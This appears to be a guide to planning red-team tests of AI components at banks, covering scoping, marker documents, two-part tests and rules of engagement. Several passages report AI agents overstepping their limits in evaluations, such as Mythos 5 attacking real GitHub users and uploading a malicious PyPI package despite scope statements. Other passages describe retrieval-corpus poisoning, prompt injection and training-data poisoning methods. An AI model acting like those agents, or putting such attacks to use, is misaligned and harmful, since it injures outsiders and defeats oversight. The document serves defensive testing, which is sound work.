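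The agents did not break out of AISI's secure environment. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had not told them to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent think it could not solve the task within the intended limits, though AISI saw similar behaviour in runs without that mistake.

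AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data. It stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The behaviour had begun three days before the alert, but AISI had not been monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

Stopping the agents did not remove what they had put on GitHub. AISI needed GitHub's help to delete it and notify the users involved, and it contacted other affected parties separately. Some of the material had already influenced the test, because agents in later runs found and used accounts and messages that one agent had left. AISI then suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

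### What the October investigations found

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%, involved unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

One possible explanation is that the model treated everyone it met as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated copy of the situation, described in AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

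The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI repeatedly edited the model's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. This suggests that a written statement of scope, which a bank would expect a human tester to follow, might be poor protection with this model.

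When Anthropic restarted the exercise from one point in the original record, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI found similar problems in models from other companies. All these experiments involved cyber tests, so they do not give a rate for an agent that processes invoices.

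AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and GitHub helped with the clean-up, but that outcome owed a lot to outsiders. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped the agent. AISI (2026) now maintains that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

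### Other tests that reached real systems

Anthropic disclosed incidents in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had given it access. In one incident, a fictional target company shared its name with a real website, and the model compromised the real site, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

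In another case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Kumari reports that security scanners installed the package, which exposed credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. PyPI later removed the package, but that could not undo the intrusion. Meta also reported that an outside tester had mistakenly given Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access, and that the model altered a real website's database.

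The causes differed, since AISI intended to provide internet access and the two companies did not. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Monitoring would have shortened these incidents, but an alert may arrive only after an agent has sent a message or entered a database. To prevent such actions, the software has to block the call before it runs.

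## Deciding which attacks to run live and which on a copy

Before testing starts, the control team must decide how far the testers may take each attack on an AI component. It can approve the whole attack on the live system, approve it there with limits, split it between the live system and a test copy, confine it to a copy, or discuss it without running it.

The European and British rules do not explain how to make this choice for AI components. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research where work on AI security would achieve most. The experts ranked specifications for top-tier AI red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness, which suggests the field still lacks good ones. Some of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells red-team tests.

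### A procedure for choosing

A control team can build a procedure from the four conditions for a recoverable action:

1. Write down what the bank does not know and what it would do differently once it knew.
2. Divide the attack into steps and check each one against the conditions in order: the effects stay in scope, the bank knows about every change, it can restore a good earlier state, and a halt stops the harm.
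3. Estimate how many people outside the test each step could affect before a halt.
4. If a step fails, look for a technical limit that would make it pass.
5. For each step, choose the most realistic option that passes.

Checking the conditions in order saves work. A false page on the public web fails the scope condition even with good logs and backups, because the bank cannot stop search engines from copying it. The false notice about recalling transfers also fails the scope condition, because customers would act on the answers. Gaining write access to the payments department's folder can meet all four conditions if the testers log what they did and give up the access afterwards.

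The team should review the steps in each attack, because an attack's name gives little idea of its consequences. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prompt injection that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent with tools take irreversible actions. The same malicious email might therefore be acceptable in a test of the invented bank's assistant but unacceptable in a test of its invoice agent.

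| Option | When to choose it | Example at the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Live run | Every step passes without special limits | Obtain a login that can edit the payments folder |
| Limited live run | A technical limit makes every step pass | Send crafted payments between test accounts and exclude them from retraining |
| Two-part test | Gaining access passes, but using it fails | Plant a marker document in the live corpus and a false notice in a copy |
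| Test copy | Even a harmless version could spread in ways the bank cannot trace | Poison the fraud model's training data |
| Discussion exercise | A copy could not answer the question either | Decide how to compensate customers who received a wrong deadline |

### Estimating who could be affected before a halt

The time before a halt consists of the time to notice a problem, the time to decide to stop and the time to remove the change. If *λ* is the number of harmful decisions an hour, the expected total is

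*λ* × (*t*_notice + *t*_decide + *t*_remove)

For the false recall deadline, *λ* was 0.25. Suppose the testers notice a problem after 30 minutes, the control team takes another 30 to decide, and staff need an hour to clear the index and the cache. The bank should expect 0.5 harmful decisions in those two hours, with a 39% chance of at least one. A delay of three days, like the one at the UK AI Security Institute, would raise the expected number to 18.

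A low estimate is much more reliable if software enforces it. If only test accounts can retrieve the notice, *λ* is zero for as long as the restriction works. Running the test on a quiet weekend lowers *λ* only if customers happen not to ask about recalls. The team should also estimate the worst single case, because an average can hide it.

The recoverability scale in NIST's 2012 guide to handling security incidents can help with part of this decision. It graded a recovery as "regular" if existing staff could complete it in a predictable time, "supplemented" if they needed extra resources, "extended" if the time was unpredictable and they needed outside help, and "not recoverable" if recovery was impossible. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, is a later revision of the guide built around NIST's Cybersecurity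 Framework 2.0, so a team that uses the four grades should copy their definitions into its own plan.

The scale works for rating repairs to systems. Deleting a marker document would rate as "regular", and retraining the fraud model early might rate as "supplemented". But removing the false notice could also rate as "regular", even if 18 people had already acted on it. A control team therefore needs to record lasting consequences separately, and a bad result there should override a good rating for the repair.

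### The case for live testing

The Bank of England has good reasons to insist on testing live systems where it can. Real attackers may have months to prepare and are not bound by the limits placed on testers. A criminal with access to a bank's corpus could leave a false notice there for weeks, rewording it until the bank's assistant repeated it.

Copies also come to differ from the systems they represent. If the bank copied its corpus on 1 March and attacked the copy on 15 March, employees would have made 2,800 edits in between. That is a small number for a corpus of 200,000 documents, but one of those edits might be the correction that defeats the attack. Differences in software matter more. Someone may have switched off a content filter to get the copy running, or connected the copy to a newer version of the language model.

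Another objection is that a bank could call a component too dangerous to test live when it is just badly protected. The Bank of England expects testing firms to tell the regulator if they suspect that a client has manipulated the scope to exclude vulnerable or important systems. A bank that moves its weakest AI component to a copy to protect its customers could look much the same from outside. A written record of the condition that failed and the limits the team considered would help the regulator distinguish honest caution from manipulation.

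An EU bank has less room to choose, because DORA lacks CBEST's exception for legal or ethical constraints. Moving the whole test to a copy would not meet the bank's duty to test live systems. It can test the route into the AI component on the live system and run only the harmful last step on the copy, much as testers simulating a ransomware attack stop before encrypting anything. The control team should agree in advance with the test manager on how to treat the evidence from the copy.

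### What the last step would add

The main argument against finishing an attack is that the people it would harm have not agreed to it. The bank's managers can accept the risk of an outage on the bank's behalf, but they cannot consent for a customer who loses the chance to recover a payment. CBEST allows for this argument in its exception for ethical constraints. The Bank of England also recognises that some scenarios, such as flooding a service with traffic, may be out of scope for a test.

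Finishing the attack may also provide surprisingly little evidence. Suppose the bank wants to know how often its assistant repeats the false deadline after retrieving the notice. If the true rate is 60%, the margin of error for *n* questions, at the usual 95% level, is about

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*)

With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is three percentage points. The live assistant would retrieve the notice for about 100 questions a day, so collecting 1,000 would take ten days. In that time, it would give 600 wrong answers, and people would act on 60 of them. A one-hour live run would be much safer but would collect about four questions, too few to distinguish a 35% rate from a 60% rate. On a copy, testers could ask all 1,000 questions in an afternoon without misleading anyone.

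The calculation covers only chance variation. If the copy uses a different reranker from the live system, asking more questions will only give a more precise estimate for the copy. The calculation also leaves out what employees do with an answer. A clerk who sees an unfamiliar notice might phone the payments department, and the bank can't learn from a copy how often that happens. The bank could ask volunteers to handle invented cases with the copy, but people who know they are in a study may check answers more carefully than usual.

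### Carlini and colleagues' expired domains

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that researchers can show an attack is feasible without carrying it out. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and serve different images from the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets.

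To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received an altered picture. Each domain's home page showed a notice that explained the study, gave a contact address and offered to return the domain to its previous owner.

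The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them unrelated to the datasets. The researchers therefore counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on their six domains, including some from each domain. At least half of that address's requests to the domains also had to be for that dataset. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

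Researchers tested poisoning on a local copy of a dataset with about 400 million images. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A second attack, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as sexual or otherwise unsuitable, worked more than 90% of the time.

The researchers could not tell from the download count how many people went on to train a model or filtered the images first. The evidence was still enough to persuade people to act. After the researchers notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, six datasets adopted the integrity checks they recommended. A bank's managers may likewise not need to see a customer lose money before they pay for a repair.

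Carlini and colleagues also considered Wikipedia, whose scheduled snapshots many developers use as training data. Volunteers usually reverse malicious edits within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then keeps the false text. The researchers studied the timing by checking which ordinary edits from around 1 June 2022 appeared in that day's snapshot. A bank could measure the delay in its ingestion job the same way, without planting anything, by comparing when employees saved last month's documents with when the chunks reached the index.

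### Marker documents

A marker document is a harmless, labelled document that testers plant to show that they can write to a corpus and that the system will retrieve what they wrote. At the invented bank, it could be a one-page note about an imaginary form, QX-7714. The note would contain a random code word, the test's code name and a control team member's phone number, but no instructions to the model and no claims about real procedures.

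The testers save the note in the payments folder, wait for the ingestion job and ask the assistant about form QX-7714 from a test account. If the reply contains the code word, their text has passed through every stage from the folder to the answer. They also record how long this took, which filters examined the note and whether the blue team reacted. If an employee finds the note and phones to report it, the control team needs a cover story. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) mentions a local penetration test as a cover story that can explain a detection without ending the secret exercise.

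Only test accounts should be able to retrieve the marker. A file in a shared folder normally inherits the folder's list of readers, so someone who runs the ingestion job may have to add an exception for the marker. That person would then have to know about the test.

The control team should also find out whether the system checks permissions before or after it selects chunks. Some systems select the five closest chunks and then remove any that the user is not allowed to see. In such a system, a hidden marker could still push a genuine chunk out of a real user's results. An imaginary form reduces this risk because few genuine questions resemble it.

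The same choice of subject makes the marker easier to retrieve than a real attack, because no other document mentions form QX-7714. A false notice about recalls would have to compete with the bank's genuine 12-page procedure. A harmless note may also pass a filter that would block a false one. The marker therefore proves that the route exists, but the testers need a copy to find out what an attacker could send along it.

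### Two-part tests and the other options for the corpus

A two-part test puts a marker document on the live system and the harmful text on a copy. The copy should have the same documents, chunking, embedding model, filters, reranker, standing instructions and language model as the live assistant, and no connection to real users or outside systems. Because the copy contains the bank's internal documents, the bank has to give it the same protection as the original and delete it afterwards.

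The testers plant the false notice in the copy and ask it many questions about recalls, taken from old logs with the customers' details removed. They count how often the copy retrieves the notice and how often the model's answers present the false deadline as correct. The live part of the test shows that an attacker could put a document in the corpus, and the part run on the copy estimates what would happen next.

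The options for testing the corpus provide different evidence:

| What the bank wants to know | False notice live for everyone | Marker document for test accounts | Test copy alone | Two-part test | Discussion exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker write to the live corpus? | Shown | Shown | Not shown | Shown | Not shown |
| Do content filters stop the text? | Shown | Shown for harmless text | Shown if the copy has the same filters | Harmless text live, false text on the copy | Not shown |
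| Does the system retrieve it? | Shown | Route shown, with little competition | Shown for the copied documents | Route shown live, competition on the copy | Not shown |
| Does the model repeat the false claim? | Shown, but slowly | Not shown | Shown over many questions | Shown on the copy | Not shown |
| Does the blue team notice? | Shown | Shown for the write | Not shown | Shown for the write | Defenders describe what they would do |
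| How do users react? | Shown at their expense | Not shown | Only with volunteers | Only with volunteers | Staff describe what they would do |

The two-part test is the best choice for this attack because it answers the first four questions reasonably well without giving a customer a false deadline. Its main weakness is that the marker tests only whether the blue team notices an unusual file. The team might miss the file but notice a sudden contradiction between two recall procedures, or notice the file but miss the contradiction.

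A limited live run could provide more evidence about the model. The bank's engineers could leave the false notice out of the corpus and add it to the prompt only for questions from a test account, so that only the testers would see the live model's answers. The engineers would have to keep those answers out of the cache and the user ratings. This method would not show whether the system would have retrieved the notice from the corpus.

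### Running a model without letting its outputs take effect

The same idea works for components that make decisions. The bank could send crafted payments to its live fraud model through a separate scoring service that returns scores only to the testers, so the payment system could not act on them to release or hold money. Engineers often call this setup shadow mode when they use it to compare a new model with the current one. It lets a red team test the exact model in use, but it bypasses the controls in the payment system that might have caught the attack.

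An agent is harder to run this way because its next step depends on the result of the last one. If the software blocks an email, the agent may try another route or give up. The software can instead falsely confirm that the email was sent and let the agent continue. That keeps the sequence realistic for a few steps, until the agent looks for a reply or finds the message missing from the sent-mail folder.

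A simulated environment solves this problem by keeping everything in it consistent. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 50 such environments in 14 fields, including imitations of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. The imitation tools have the same names, descriptions and input formats as the originals. When an agent sends a simulated payment, the simulated account balance changes. A program checks the final state, for example to see whether an unauthorised payment went through, and the testers can afterwards return everything to a saved state.

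The platform's benchmark has 3,876 attack tasks. Third-party attacks, such as a malicious email sent to the agent, had success rates ranging from 17.7% for OpenClaw running GPT-5.5 to 55.7% for Google's agent software running Gemini 3 Pro. Chen and colleagues kept attacks that had already succeeded against another agent, so these rates do not estimate how often a random attack would work. Newer models have since appeared.

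Third-party attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 46.7% of the time when it ran in OpenAI's agent software, but 35.6% of the time when it ran in OpenClaw. A bank that tested a copy of its invoice agent with the same language model but different software around it could therefore get a misleading result.

The researchers also found that some agents carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. A tester who read only the final reply would count that as a successful defence. In a live system, any payment the agent made would already have gone, so testers should judge an agent by the state of the accounts and mailboxes when it finishes.

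Chen and colleagues argue that security results can transfer to real systems because the imitation tools closely match the real ones. That is a sensible reason to start with such a platform, which could help a bank discard weak attacks before the formal test. But the platform does not include the bank's suppliers, contracts, approval rules or monitoring, and the invoice agent's behaviour may depend on all of them.

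### How far results on copies carry over

No published study seems to measure how well attack results on a copy of a RAG system predict results on the live one, but research on cyber-defence simulators gives reasons for caution. According to *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), most work with these simulators evaluates its methods only in the simulator, often because the simulator is too abstract for the methods to transfer easily to a real network. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) adds that a more detailed simulation narrows the gap between simulated and real networks but isn't enough to close it, partly because designers also have to model attackers and ordinary users realistically.

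Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured the gap for AI agents that control smart homes. They ran the same tasks in a simulator and on real devices, with a camera to check what the lights did. One of their measures was the risk of false clearance:

P(fails on the real system | passes in the simulator)

All 240 trials with lights passed in the simulator, but the camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second. In one set of trials, an agent switched a light off and checked it a tenth of a second later. All five attempts passed in the simulator, but the camera showed the light still on each time. When the researchers waited for the light to settle, every trial passed.

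The timing problem also applies to a bank's retrieval corpus, but the failure rate does not, because a brief delay in a lamp has little to do with a retrieval corpus. A copy may index a document at once, while the live system waits for the nightly ingestion job and serves cached answers for another day. An attack that works within a minute on the copy could appear to fail live if the testers check too early.

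Building a second copy may not help much. Zhan and colleagues tried a second simulator, and its results matched the first's on every case both covered. Only measurements on real devices exposed their shared errors. Two copies of the bank's assistant, built by the same team from the same documentation, would probably share errors too.

Measurements from the real system were more useful. The researchers used earlier trials to estimate which kinds of simulator result were likely to be wrong, then stopped changing those estimates before testing them. The estimates beat a simpler prediction in all 11 later sessions.

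A bank could calibrate its copy with marker documents in a similar way. The testers would put the same marker in the live corpus and the copy, then use test accounts to ask both systems the same 60 questions. Suppose the live system retrieves the marker for 54 questions, and the copy retrieves it for 51 of those and no others. The two systems would agree on 57 of the 60 questions, or 95%. The testers could investigate the three differences, which might come from a missing filter or an old version of the index.

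If the live system and the copy agree closely on markers, that would support the copy's results for retrieval. It would be much weaker evidence of whether the live model would treat a false notice as true, because the markers contain no false claims. To assess that, the bank has to either confirm that both systems use the same model version and instructions or run the limited test in which only test accounts receive the false text. Nie and colleagues found that chunking and reranking can greatly change an attack's success rate, so published results for simplified systems are a poor substitute for these checks.

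### Joint exercises with the defenders

The European Commission allows "purple teaming", in which testers and defenders work together, at two points in a test. During active testing, it is a last resort and must be limited. The ECB requires the leader of the control team to suspend the test first and the test manager to approve the change in advance.

One possible justification for the switch is a risk of disruption that was difficult to foresee. A control team that already knows a false notice would mislead customers has foreseen that risk, so it should not plan a joint exercise for the active phase. The ECB warns against treating the option as a relaxation of the rules, and a test manager can invalidate a test that breaks them.

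The closure phase is a better place for the attacks that the testers could not run. It already includes a compulsory joint exercise, and the European Commission lets the teams use it for issues they could not test earlier. By then the defenders know about the test, so they can watch for problems and intervene quickly.

The ECB even accepts that teams may explore high-risk scenarios on live systems at this stage. That permission needs care with an AI component. A defender who is ready to delete a false notice can remove it within minutes instead of days, but customers who ask about recalls in those minutes still have not agreed to be part of the test. The four conditions apply to joint exercises as well as secret ones.

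A "collaborative proof-of-concept" suits the second half of a two-part test. The ECB recommends it when the red team cannot safely demonstrate a weakness on production systems alone, and allows the teams to run only some of the steps, use dummy data or work on testing systems. The testers could plant the false notice in the copy while the defenders watched its logs and tried to write an alert for it. This would also provide some of the missing evidence about detection.

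In "catch-and-release", the defenders know a test is under way and report each suspicious event through an agreed channel. If the event is part of the test, they let the testers continue. The bank might use catch-and-release if the blue team found the first marker document late in the active phase and blocked the account that had planted it. The testers could then carry on towards the remaining flags, and the bank would still learn which of the testers' actions the defenders could detect.

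Some questions need only a discussion. The ECB calls this a tabletop exercise and recommends it for consequences that reach far beyond the test. Senior managers and the people who run the affected business can take part. At the invented bank, the head of payments might start from the results from the copy and explain how staff would find 18 people who had acted on a wrong deadline.

People in such discussions can give confident answers that nobody has checked. If the head of payments says that staff would search the assistant's logs, the control team can ask staff to try it with a genuine document. Staff would choose an ordinary procedure from the corpus and list every answer that relied on it in the past three days. If they could not produce the list, the bank would have found a serious weakness without planting any false text.

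## Writing the rules of engagement for AI components

The control team's choices about what to run live protect customers only if the testers can follow them without guessing. In a TIBER-EU test, most of the rules of engagement go into the red team test plan, which the testers write after the threat intelligence provider delivers its report. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) specifies the required content but lets the testers choose the format.

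### What a test plan must contain

None of the nine items the ECB requires is specific to AI, but each can include the details an AI component needs.

| Required content | What to add for an AI component |
|---|---|
| Communication channels and procedures | A contact who can pause document ingestion and model retraining |
| Progress reports | Questions sent, documents planted and documents removed since the last report |
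| Allowed and forbidden techniques | The exact text that testers may plant and the tools that an agent may use |
| Risk-management measures | Query limits, expiry times and numerical stop conditions |
| Each scenario, with its targets and flags | The evidence that captures the flag, such as a code word in a reply to a test account |
| Each expected attack path, with possible leg-ups | Every data store that the path writes to and everyone who reads the result |
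| Timetable | Dates of ingestion runs, backups and retraining |
| Peculiarities of the firm's infrastructure | The model version, the cache, and whether the system checks permissions before or after it selects chunks |
| Any additional information or resources | Test accounts and the test copy |

The ECB expects testers to describe their techniques using terms from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks. For an AI component, they can add terms from ATLAS, its AI counterpart.

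The ECB advises against any leg-up that gives the testers a flag or switches off a security control. If the flag is write access to the invented bank's payments folder and the testers get stuck, the control team could give them an ordinary employee's login and let them look for a way in, but it should not grant the write access itself.

The plan could also leak through the component it covers. If someone saves it in a folder that the assistant indexes, the assistant might reveal it to a defender who asks about upcoming security work. The control team should keep the plan out of anything the assistant indexes and avoid asking the assistant about the test. The ECB wants testers to warn the control team about this sort of mistake, and gives the example of visiting a web domain that would alert the blue team.

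### Following the data

A conventional attack path lists the machines the testers expect to cross. For an AI component, the plan should also list each data store the test could change, directly or indirectly, and each person or program that reads the component's output.

The bank's fraud model shows why both lists matter. Besides the payment history, the retraining log and the fraud investigators, the lists might include a monthly report to senior managers. Fifty test payments of €400 would add €20,000 to the figures in that report.

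System diagrams show only the connections that somebody designed, so access logs are needed to see which accounts have actually read the data. The logs have to cover the longest interval between scheduled reads. If the bank keeps them for only 30 days, it could miss a program that reads the fraud scores once a quarter.

For each reader, the control team can write down what will keep the test data from reaching it. For the retraining pipeline, this might be a list of payment numbers to exclude. If the team has no safeguard to list for one of the readers, the step isn't ready to run live.

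### Weak and workable wording

The rule "no data poisoning" forbids too much. Taken literally, it bans even a harmless marker document, because testers add it to make the assistant reply with a code word. But a tester who interprets the rule loosely might plant a false notice for an hour and argue that such a short test does not count. It is also unclear whether the rule covers the 50 test payments, although the pipeline could train on them.

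A rule of "no damage" is too narrow. For a server, most people would take it to mean no crashes and no lost data. If a test makes an assistant give a customer the wrong recall deadline, nothing has crashed or been lost, so the tester could honestly report no damage. The rule should instead state that no person outside the test may receive an answer, score or message that test data has influenced.

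That definition needs a practical check. For the marker document, the bank can search the retrieval logs for any account outside the test that received part of it. If the system checks permissions only after selecting chunks, the bank should search the selected chunks too, because a marker chunk can displace a genuine chunk even if the permission check then removes it.

| Weak wording | What can go wrong | Workable wording |
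|---|---|---|
| Keep query volumes reasonable | Testers and engineers disagree about what is reasonable | Send the live assistant at most 40 questions an hour and 500 a day |
| Remove test data promptly | Testers delete the file but its index entries remain | Remove every part of the marker from the index and cache within 48 hours |
| Do not change the fraud model | Test payments leave today's model alone but enter next month's training data | Exclude all test payments from retraining, and postpone retraining if nobody has confirmed the exclusion |
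| Do not contact third parties | An agent sends an email that no tester asked for | Run the agent only while software blocks every recipient outside the approved list |
| Stop if there is a problem | Nobody agrees that a problem has started | Stop if any account outside the test retrieves part of the marker |

More precise rules also help the bank show that it has complied with the EU's ban on uncontrolled modification, because each rule describes a control that a regulator can check.

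### Sample clauses for the bank

The following clauses cover the marker document and the test payments. Annex A would contain the marker's full text, and Annex B would list the test accounts.

1. The testers may save one document, identical to Annex A, in the payments department's shared folder. They may not add, change or delete any other text that the live assistant can retrieve.
2. Annex A may contain an imaginary form number, a random code word, the test's code name and a contact number. It may not contain instructions, links or statements about real people, products or procedures.
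3. The testers phone the control team before they save the document. The control team first confirms that only the accounts in Annex B can retrieve it and that the bank has a snapshot of the corpus less than 24 hours old.
4. The testers may send the live assistant at most 40 questions an hour and 500 a day, all from accounts in Annex B.
5. The marker expires 48 hours after the testers save it. By then, the index and the cache must contain no part of it.
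6. The testers may send 50 payments, worth at most €20,000 in total, between accounts in Annex B from 3 to 14 March. By 24 March, the data-science contact confirms in writing that the pipeline will exclude these payments and their reversals. Without that confirmation, the bank postpones the retraining due on 1 April.
7. The testers may reword their questions freely. They need approval from the control team and the test manager before they plant different text or write to another data store.
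8. The testers stop and phone the control team if any account outside Annex B retrieves part of the marker.

The limit in clause 4 is based on the assistant's normal load. It answers 20,000 questions a day, or about 833 an hour, so 40 more an hour would add 4.8%. The load varies during the day, and the extra questions could matter more at a busy time, so the bank should also monitor how quickly the assistant responds.

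The expiry time in clause 5 must allow for the ingestion job. Suppose the testers save the marker at 6 p.m. on Monday and the job runs at 1 a.m. every night. The assistant can first retrieve the marker at 1 a.m. on Tuesday. If the testers delete the file at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, the job removes the index entries at 1 a.m. on Wednesday, 31 hours after the testers saved the marker. The test would therefore exceed a 24-hour limit even if everything worked. A 48-hour limit leaves 17 hours for an engineer to remove the entries by hand if Wednesday's run fails.

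Clause 7 deals with a tension in the ECB's advice. The ECB wants testers to be able to improvise, even with techniques the plan does not list, but requires the control team and the test manager to approve changes to the plan. At the bank, testers could choose their own phrasing for questions, since the logging and the query limit stay the same. A new document could reach new readers, so the control team would have to check where its effects might spread.

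Testers also have to share, as far as possible, the domain names, email addresses and file hashes they will use, which helps the control team distinguish the test from a real attack. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it matches only the exact file, not a chunk or summary of it. The bank should therefore add the marker's code word to the list.

### Choosing numbers for stop conditions

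Some events should stop the test the first time they happen. For example, if the marker reaches a real customer, the access restriction must have failed. Other signs of trouble also occur on normal days, so the control team needs a threshold for them that normal activity won't repeatedly trigger.

Suppose that 1% of the assistant's answers normally take more than ten seconds. Every hour, the bank checks a sample of 100 answers and counts the slow ones, *X*. If slow answers are independent, the chance of finding at least *k* of them is

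P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(100, *i*) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to 100

For *k* = 5, the chance is about 0.34%. Twelve weeks contain 2,016 hourly checks, so a rule that stopped the test at five slow answers would cause about seven needless halts on average. Raising the threshold to seven slow answers would reduce that average to 0.14.

The higher threshold also takes longer to detect a real problem. If the testers' questions made 5% of answers slow, the bank would find at least five slow answers in 56% of its hourly checks, but at least seven in only 23%. On average, it would need about two checks to detect the problem with the lower threshold and four with the higher one. The extra two hours may be acceptable for slow answers but would not be for false ones.

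Slow answers tend to cluster at busy times, so the calculation probably underestimates the number of needless halts. The bank can check by applying the rule to its logs from the previous 12 weeks and counting how often the rule would have stopped a test.

### Who has to approve

The control team and the test manager approve the whole plan. If they cannot agree on a crucial decision, each should have a formal way to escalate it to someone more senior. When a test involves an AI component, other people may also have to agree to parts of it.

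| Who | What they agree to | What the bank can do if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Control team and test manager | The whole plan and any change to it | Revise the step or drop it |
| Corpus owner | Where the marker goes and how the bank will restore the corpus | Ask senior management to decide, or use only a test copy |
| Model supplier | Attack prompts sent to its service, and how long it keeps them | Ask only ordinary questions on the live system |
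| Owners of outside data or services | Any change to their data or extra load on their systems | Imitate their service on the test copy |

The ECB's table of who approves each part of a test does not include the corpus owner, so senior managers could overrule the owner. But the owner may know something nobody else does, for instance that a customer website also takes documents from the payments folder.

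The model supplier should give its permission in writing. Sinha and colleagues point out that leading AI companies often don't protect good-faith security research in their usage policies. A supplier that mistook the test for abuse might suspend the bank's account, leaving the assistant unable to answer its 20,000 questions a day. The permission should specify the account, dates and kinds of prompt, and name a contact who can lift a suspension.

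A two-part test requires less from the supplier, which is unlikely to object to an ordinary question about an imaginary form. The bank would still need permission to send attack prompts from the test copy if the copy uses the same supplier's model.

### How to involve the corpus owner without telling the blue team

The bank needs a recent snapshot of the corpus before it plants anything there. The corpus owner is often the person who can make one, but may also be the most likely to notice a strange file. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), nobody outside the control team should know about the test, and the authority may withhold the attestation if the firm inappropriately gives details of it to the blue team.

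The easiest solution is for the control team to check the backups without asking anyone. If the bank already takes a snapshot every night, a team member with access to the backup records can check that the latest one is complete. The control team could also arrange an ordinary restoration drill some weeks before the test, which would let staff practise without knowing why.

If the bank has no suitable backup, the corpus owner could join the control team, but the ECB wants the team to be as small as possible and the test manager must validate any new member. The ECB also estimates that ordinary members spend 8 to 16 hours a week on the red-team phase, which lasts 14 or 15 weeks. That is 112 to 240 hours in total, far more than it takes to make a snapshot.

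A better option is to bring in the owner as an occasional expert. The ECB allows this for specialist skills such as legal advice. These experts learn the outline of the test and may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The control team should get the test manager's written agreement first, because the guidance does not explain exactly how this option fits with the rule that only the control team may know about the test.

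The ECB's TIBER-EU framework defines the blue team as all staff who are outside the control team and unaware of the test. The European Commission's definition covers only people who defend the firm's systems. An owner who only edits procedures would be on the blue team under the ECB's definition but not the Commission's. An owner who checks uploads for suspicious files is on the blue team under both, so the control team should look for someone else, such as an engineer who runs the backups.

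The bank can't use people who know about the test to measure detection. If two people normally review new files in the payments folder and one of them knows about the marker, the bank can test only whether the other notices it.

The same approach works for a supplier. Some of its staff can join the control team, and the ECB recommends an early, confidential conversation with a trusted contact at the supplier. The supplier's security staff can remain unaware of the test and continue to act as part of the blue team.

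### The "hypocrite commits" experiment

Outside parties are easy to forget because a tester can often reach them without breaking into anything. Anyone can propose a change, or patch, to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used this openness to study whether an attacker could introduce security flaws through patches that looked helpful. They called such patches "hypocrite commits".

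The University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) refers to three incorrect patches. The kernel's developers had not agreed to take part. Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* reports that the university was banned from kernel development and that the community worried about wasted work and risks to the kernel's security.

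On 26 April 2021, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They acknowledged that they had studied the community without appropriate consent and approval, and that they should have worked with it first.

Expert review had not prevented the problem. Corbet (2021) recounts in *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper* that two of the conference's four reviewers had voted to accept the paper and the other two had leaned towards accepting it, which put it in the top 5% of submissions. After the withdrawal, the IEEE S&P Program Committee's *IEEE S&P’21 Program Committee Statement Regarding The “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021) outlined changes to how future conferences would handle ethical concerns. A bank could make a similar mistake if it treated a technically sound plan as proof that everyone affected had agreed.

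The researchers did face a difficulty, since developers who expected bad patches would have examined them more carefully. They could have asked a few senior developers for permission and kept the experiment secret from the rest, much as a control team does. That would have been much better, though still weaker than a bank's consent to a test of its own staff, because kernel developers work for many different employers or as volunteers, and no single manager can consent for all of them.

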